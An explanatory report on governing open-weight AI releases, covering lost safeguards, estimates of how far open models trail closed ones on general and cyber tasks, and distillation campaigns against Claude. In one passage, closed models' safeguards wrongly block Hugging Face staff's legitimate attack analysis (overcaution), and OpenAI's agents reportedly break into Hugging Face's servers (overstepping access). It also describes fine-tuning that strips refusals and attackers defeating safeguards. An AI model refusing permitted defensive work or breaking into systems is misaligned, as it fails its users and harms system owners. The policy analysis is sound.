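# Evaluating and Governing the Release of Open-Weight AI Models

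## What publishing a model's weights means

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, called weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. A closed model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. The most capable models of 2026 are closed, but companies in China, the United States and France publish weights for models that trail them by months. Developers cannot recall published copies. Governments, AI companies and safety researchers disagree about whether some models are too dangerous to publish and what anyone can still do once copies have spread.

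A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that function. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through the model, compare each prediction with what actually followed, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights determine how the model behaves, including how well it answers chemistry questions, how well it writes code, and which requests it refuses. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter explainer from June 2026, puts the file for a large model at several hundred gigabytes, but some are far larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, or about 1.4 terabytes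 after heavy compression.

Developers can also resume training on a finished model, which is called fine-tuning and costs a small fraction of the original training run. According to AI Central, a company can adapt a general-purpose model to a specialised task in hours on one high-end graphics processor. A model as large as K3.1 Pro would need far more hardware. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can use the same method to teach it something else. A derivative is a model made from a published one by fine-tuning, merging or compressing it. Distillation is a different technique, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. It doesn't require access to the other model's weights.

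### From closed service to downloadable file

Developers have many options between offering a closed service and disclosing everything about a model. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max Preview, launched in November 2026, is close to fully closed. According to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, customers can use it only through a monthly subscription, and Alibaba has not published its size, test scores or any plan to release the weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro as a service in late October and published the weights twelve days later. This resembles staged release, in which a developer first offers a model through a controlled service and publishes its weights only after further checks, but twelve days leaves little time for those checks.

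Developers usually publish weights under a licence. Meta released its small Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few conditions. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Such terms work on companies with something to lose, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that they do much against misuse. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, they cite allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

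The most open releases are fully open-source models. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with the training data, training code and evaluation methods, and a Swiss public consortium has done much the same with a national model. Almost no other developer releases this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that defines the term for software, and found that none supplied the required information about training data. In everyday use, people often don't distinguish "open source" from "open weights". People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro open source and then explains that, for AI models, the phrase mainly means open weights.

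The missing parts matter to a hospital or bank that wants to know what a model was trained on, and to scientists who want to reproduce the model. They matter much less for misuse, because running or altering a model requires only the weights and enough code to load them. Özcan and colleagues therefore focus on governing access to weights rather than openness in general.

Companies also decide model by model whether to publish weights. In August 2026 Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its Max line, but three months later it kept the model's successor closed. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October and withheld the more advanced Muse Wonder. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons for generally keeping the best systems private, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

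### What the developer gives up

The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers of closed models layer their safeguards so that when one fails another may hold. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Staff also watch for patterns of misuse across accounts. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the system through which users reach Claude, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out.

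A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of most of those layers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer loses the means to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A hosting provider, which runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access, can add classifiers and close accounts, but someone running the model on a private machine can leave these safeguards out. Refusals remain in the weights, but AISI says they are often easy to reverse, and its testers found recent open-weight models "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

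Publishing a model's weights is permanent, which makes flaws harder to fix. When a closed developer finds a flaw, it changes the model behind the interface, and every customer gets the new version at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected file, but nobody has to switch, and the people the correction was meant to stop have the most reason to keep the old one. Missing a danger in testing is therefore more serious for an open-weight model than for a closed one, which the developer can still repair after launch. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that attackers could study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

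Two things narrow the difference between open and closed models. First, safeguards on closed models can also fail. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Second, many people who can download a model can't run it. ITHome notes that a single consumer machine has essentially no chance of running K3.1 Pro. It is unclear how long hardware requirements will keep casual users out, since Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two connected desktop Macs. Hardware requirements have never kept out anyone able to rent servers.

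### What users gain

Many users want a model that its developer cannot control. A company that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer. Qianlong's *中国开源模型在全球产业端加速落地* (2026), a Chinese state media report from a technology conference in Lisbon, says the British financial company Revolut has replaced coding assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic with Z.ai's GLM. About 2,000 engineers now use it by default, and a Revolut manager said the cost of AI calls had fallen by nearly 90%. That is the company's own figure, relayed by an outlet with a national interest in the story, but better evidence from AISI also points to lower costs, which help attackers as well as companies. On cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used advertised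 prices, so real costs may differ.

Stability is a less obvious advantage of open weights. Closed developers retire old models, sometimes with 60 days' notice, and every product built on one must switch to another model or stop working. Downloaded weights keep working as they did. People can also use them in places where nobody would build a commercial service. Mozilla's examples include a phone model that diagnoses cassava disease for East African farmers who have no signal. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports that a UN scientific panel told governments in November 2026 that they could deploy or adapt open-weight models instead of building their own.

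Publishing a model's weights lets researchers outside the large companies examine and alter them, which they cannot do through a closed service. Some safety work, including part of AISI's own, requires this access. Open weights can also help defenders against cyberattacks. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that openness broadens defence and lets outsiders find and fix flaws. CBS News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier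 to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have a commercial interest in the question. The Hugging Face case shows that closed models' safeguards can obstruct legitimate defenders, but it is not evidence of whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. There is also little direct evidence of open weights' economic value, so Özcan and colleagues had to argue from studies of open science and open-source software.

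### Who tests and who publishes

Pre-release safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. AISI's cyber tests, for example, include a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded novice could solve to others that require ten years' experience. Another test uses a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where the model must carry out a 32-step attack by itself. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into tools, prompts or extra training to bring out a model's full ability. Too little effort makes a model look safer than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that worst-case evaluation of an open-weight model must also cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning,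 since others can modify the version the developer releases.

Most of this testing takes place at a few closed-model developers, AISI, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This is partly because testers looking for new dangers start with the most capable models, which have consistently been closed, and partly because the work is largely voluntary. The practice is spreading. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access, cites a finding that the number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025. But Özcan and colleagues found the quality very uneven, and noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight series of 2025 with no public assessment against its own framework.

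Governments have not filled the gap in pre-release testing. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, a Reuters story in The Standard. AISI tests open-weight models, but it planned to examine Moonshot's Kimi K3 only after the weights were public, too late for a bad result to stop the release. Some open-weight developers take precautions before release. Moonshot says that it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and that the published version solves 81% of the problems on its internal cyber test, compared with 90.5% without the restrictions.

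Until early 2025, Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight family. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, four months after OpenAI had announced its first. Other Chinese firms followed, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* describes. Chinese firms still lead, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, counts most of the capable open-weight models as Chinese. American companies responded in the autumn with releases covered in Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* and UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. Europe's main entry comes from Mistral, whose release PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* covers.

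| Developer | Country | Leading open-weight model, late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | ITHome |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | China | GLM-5.3 | Hedlin |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash | Hedlin |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max (weights announced in August) | OhmyNews |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 (preview weights in August, final weights promised) | OhmyNews |
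| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open (October) | Anews |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron family | UA.News |
| Reflection | United States | First enterprise models (October) | PYMNTS |
| Amazon | United States | Its first open-weight model (December) | UA.News |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 (November) | PYMNTS |

K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard built from real users' sessions. Chinese models' share of use depends on the measure. In the week to December 3, they produced 73% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, while American models produced 19%. But American models accounted for 81% of app downloads in the third quarter, a broader measure that UA.News also reports. Neither measure separates open-weight models from closed ones.

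With so many publishers, the danger of any one release depends on what is already available. Evaluators use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools make possible. The comparison also includes closed models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it did about as well on AISI's 70 cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released as a closed service four months earlier. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI values the lag because defenders who know what the closed model can do may use part of it, called the preparation window, to get ready. They are not obliged to do so, and the value of early testing is unclear if equal capability can be downloaded months later.

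## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ partly because evaluators test different abilities and partly because they convert scores into months differently. One open-weight model can trail by six months in general ability and by four in hacking. The same test results can give a gap of four months or six, depending on which scores an evaluator treats as equal.

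### From scores to dates

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the earliest closed model that did as well as an open-weight model on the same tests, then subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testing body CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, so the overall lag is 187 days, or about six months. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026, so the cyber lag is 131 days, or just over four months.

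It is important to measure the lag from the earliest closed model that matched an open-weight model's score, because companies keep releasing smaller, cheaper closed models that score below the frontier, the best result any model has achieved so far. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, GLM-5.2 scores 152.0. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 152.2 and came out four months before GLM-5.2. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.1 three months before that, so the lag on this index is about seven months.

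Another method fixes a set of scores in advance, such as every five points on a test, and measures how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reaches each score. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and no open-weight model did so until April 2026, eight months later. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155 in December 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed that score in July 2026, seven months later.

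Comparing the dates when open and closed models first reach a given score makes the lag easy to follow over the years, but a tiny measurement error can shift the result by months. GPT-5.2 Pro cleared 155 by less than a tenth of a point. If it had fallen just short, the lag would have been counted from GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and would have been five months. The method also gives the wrong lag if nobody tested the model that crossed first.

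### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it. Evaluators therefore combine many benchmarks, often with item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams taken by people. CAISI gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability

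p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and more often the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On the scale CAISI publishes, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If a model solves half the tasks at some difficulty, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91% of them.

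The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, because the fitted difficulties put their results on a common scale. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It used the same approach to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a set of hacking challenges after testing it on only a sample of them. Epoch AI's index is similar but fits a separate curve for each benchmark, so the same gain in ability can raise scores more steeply on one benchmark than on another. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to those two.

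Reducing a model's ability to one number assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit that assumption well. It scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%. But on PortBench, a test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks, so GLM-5.2 has two lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the organisation's work on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

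### Epoch's general estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models had lagged behind the best models, on average, since January 2023. It drew one line through the best scores of any model over time and another through the best open-weight scores, then measured how many months apart the lines were at each score. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch rounded to three in its headline. The average gap in scores was seven points.

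The lag varied a lot over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Epoch also thought its latest estimate of the gap was probably too large, because it had too few results to score some new open-weight models.

Epoch AI used a different procedure for 2026. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, and the average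 score gap was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

These two results seem to conflict. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that pace, an eight-point rise takes nearly seven months. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the pace was about 15 points a year, so eight points would still take more than six months. Epoch compared the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

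The 5% rule explains most of the conflict. If an open model scores a few points below a closed one but still beats it in one recalculation out of twenty, Epoch treats the two as level and counts the lag from a later date than the open model's score would justify. Epoch makes no such allowance when it measures the gap in points. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining difference is within the margin of error, since the low end of Epoch's interval is seven points, which equals six months at 14 points a year. The frontier also advances in jumps, so any conversion from points to months is approximate.

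Six months is therefore the better estimate of how far behind open-weight models were in early 2026. Four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data. A defender might still plan around four months, because being ready too early does less harm than being ready too late. But noisier test results make ties more likely, which shortens the lag reported under the rule even if the models are no closer.

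Epoch's 2026 average also includes the days between releases, when the lag grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears. CAISI and AISI instead compare release dates, so they measure the lag at its shortest.

### Cyber capabilities

For its July 2026 study, AISI used 70 short tasks from a set of 96 so that it could compare the results with older ones. Of the 70, 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.6 by four months at all four levels, and comparing it with GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, gave the same result. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The same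 models matched when AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

On the simulated company network, AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 almost seven months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The "4 to 7 months" in AISI's conclusion therefore describes one model's lag on two types of task, not a margin of error.

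DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network, where it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it came out. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer of these tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results don't show how these models would fare against a well-protected company.

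Open-weight models' lower running costs could shorten the lag in practice. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. If some of its failures are due to chance, repeated runs would make up part of the difference. Comparing models at equal token budgets would then overstate the lag for an attacker with a fixed amount of money. AISI didn't compare the models at equal cost.

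CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, using largely different tests. One, CTF-Archive, contains 285 difficult security puzzles. Another, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. This agreement between two government bodies makes the four-month figure for shorter cyber tasks fairly solid. The seven-month figure has less support because CAISI ran no equivalent of AISI's simulated network.

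Two other estimates are close to these. Lyptus Research compared models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Using 291 tasks, it found open models about 5.7 months behind, The Decoder reported. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber benchmarks.

Epoch's cyber estimate is hard to reconcile with AISI's. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with closed models from January or February 2026, around the time Opus 4.6 came out. But GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, had already matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, and Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a significant advance in hacking. The choice of tests probably accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) describes an earlier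 version of the organisation's cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most measured how well a model exploits known flaws, and the set included AISI's short tasks and simulated networks. The two estimates may therefore share some data, but Epoch's gives more weight to writing exploits.

### What could distort the figures

Benchmark contamination makes the lag look too short. It happens when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, so that the model scores better than it would on new problems. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in April and May 2026. That would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI tested the claim with PortBench, a private benchmark it built, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6. On that test the lag was more than four months.

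CAISI's other results also fit contamination. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six percentage points (75.3% to 81.0%) on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, but by 36 points (41.7% to 78.0%) on PortBench. Contamination may not fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, since fixing a bug and rewriting a whole program are different skills, and scores bunch together near the top of an easier test. But Epoch AI says that open-weight models generally trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. It suggests that developers of open-weight models may work harder to raise public scores, and warns that its four-month figure may be too low as a result.

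Weak elicitation can make the lag look too long. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used an answer format that Z.ai recommended, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that a faulty installation wasn't lowering the model's scores.

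The token budget can have a larger effect than any of these adjustments. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Lyptus found that the length of tasks models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget equaled about ten months of progress, more than the lag itself. The lag may therefore differ from one budget to another, especially if closed models make better use of the extra tokens.

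Lag estimates also leave out closed-model capabilities that open-weight models haven't matched yet. They measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open-weight models. Defenders would rather know how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed ones, which nobody can measure yet. GPT-5.5 Pro took the top score on Epoch's general index past 160 in April 2026, and by early August no open-weight model had reached that level. A threshold method records no lag for that score until one does, so the slowest cases enter the average last.

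This matters most for cyber capabilities, because closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GLM-5.2 at 21%. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind the old trend line, they would need more than a year to match Mythos Preview, but they could also jump as closed models did. AISI warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April advance.

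Older benchmarks can hide such jumps. Epoch found that many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, with both models close to the maximum score. Harder tests later showed a clear difference. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on a saturated test may likewise be well behind it.

Release dates are another source of error, because closed developers often have their best models for some time before the public does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, so it can miss a closed model that its developer is holding back. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article, American companies tend to take months to release their models, which makes Chinese developers look closer to the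 frontier than they are. An accurate measure of the lag between public releases may therefore understate the technical gap between the companies.

For open models, the release date can be uncertain by a few weeks because developers may announce a model before publishing its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch dates Kimi K3 to July 16, although Moonshot had scheduled the weights for the end of that month. The date the weights are published is the right one for studying misuse by people who run a model themselves, and using it adds about two weeks to the lag in both cases.

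### Whether the gap is narrowing

The published estimates don't show a general narrowing.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months (3.5 before rounding) |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 without the 5% rule) |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
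| AISI | Cyber | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | Models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures are the best evidence that the gap is narrowing, because AISI measured both periods itself and used tasks that allowed a comparison over time. But the two ranges overlap, the newer one depends on a single leading model, and AISI has published only a summary of its 2025 results. The results are evidence that the gap narrowed on AISI's cyber tests up to June 2026, but AISI says they can't be extended to other capabilities.

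Epoch's general estimates rose instead, from three months to four. That isn't good evidence of a widening gap either, because Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, and four months is within the confidence interval of the earlier one. The earlier estimate is also an average over almost three years, including periods when the gap nearly closed, while the later one covers five months. Epoch's October estimate for cyber is higher than both, but it measures a different ability.

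The lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. Epoch AI found that the best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. A four-month lag equals two points at the slower pace and almost five at the faster one. The lag in months is therefore more useful for estimating when open-weight models will gain a capability, and the difference in points for comparing what two models can do today.

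A single release can change the lag substantially. On Epoch's index, closed models had reached GLM-5.2's score seven months before it came out in June 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a month later. Closed models had first passed its score on March 5, less than five months before Moonshot planned to release its weights. That one model shortened the lag by about two months, nearly as much as the narrowing AISI found between 2025 and 2026.

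## Why open-weight models catch up, and whether restraint changes that

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the leading closed developers, yet trail them by only months. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower can make up the difference by waiting for training to get cheaper, copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff, training on the leader's outputs or stealing its weights. A developer that holds a model back closes off only some of these routes, so the value of restraint depends on which routes its rivals use.

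### Independent training at falling cost

Epoch AI estimates that better training methods and data cut the cost of developing an equally capable model to about a third each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget would match today's leading model in about two years, because costs would have fallen about tenfold. If it also tripled its budget every year, it would take about one year. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14.

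Falling costs therefore explain a good part of the catching up, but probably not all of it. The comparison is rough because the tenfold gap is in total spending, and companies use most of their compute for experiments, so the gap in compute behind any one model can be smaller. Between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, that gap was also about tenfold, though Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess.

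Followers could also close the gap by inventing better methods than the leaders. A shortage of compute gives them a reason to try, and DeepSeek has produced several methods that greatly reduce the compute needed. But Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers innovate faster overall. Testing ideas takes compute, and some ideas save more compute in larger training runs. Both facts favour richer companies. Google and OpenAI had plenty of compute when they developed the modern language model and the reasoning model.

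### Copied methods and staff moves

Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it, and a follower can start as soon as it knows that something works. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, came close to reproducing it within seven months of its debut. The team's version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies had reasoning models within months of o1, and some of these models were trained with several times less compute.

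Epoch AI thinks copying is far from enough to offset a tenfold difference. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed the need to do research. Leaders can also copy followers, more easily when the followers publish their work.

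SemiAnalysis gives copying more weight. It describes a cycle in which one company leaps ahead and the others work out what it did. It also finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a generation halves with each generation. That finding covers only the first closed model of each generation, so it doesn't conflict with an average lag that hasn't clearly narrowed.

People who change jobs can carry unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, for example, but they also move to companies with more compute, which pay better. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It has no estimate of how much capability spreads through job changes, but the pay gap suggests that more talent moves to the leading companies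 than away from them.

### Distillation and theft

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model on them. One experiment used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher for smaller student models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A student with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against R1's 71.5%. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. A small student can thus learn a narrow skill well while missing much of the teacher's broader knowledge.

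Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, though not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. If, as an illustration, it cut the compute by a factor of four, the tenfold gap would shrink to two and a half. Falling costs would close that gap in ten months on a fixed budget, or five months on a budget that triples every year, and both figures are near the measured lags. Distillation and falling costs together could therefore produce a lag of months without any great breakthrough by the followers. Distillation doesn't replace all of a follower's own work, because a model usually also needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task.

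The most detailed public accusation came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had gone through resellers that spread traffic over many accounts. It linked each campaign to a company through network addresses, metadata (the data recorded about each request) and other technical indicators. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours.

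Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered about 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 per exchange. The same assumption gives 34 billion for Moonshot and 1.5 billion for DeepSeek. The student models in the R1 experiment needed about four billion, so Moonshot's total is easily enough to matter. DeepSeek's smaller total could still matter, because Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude partly to grade answers, and grades can steer a model's training without supplying much text. None of this measures how much better the three companies' models became. Anthropic also competes with them and has long favoured export controls on chips, which it says the accusations support.

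None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claim. In June Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held over 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond, according to a report carried by Euronext. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The count has grown twelvefold since February, but some of that growth may be because Anthropic got better at spotting these exchanges.

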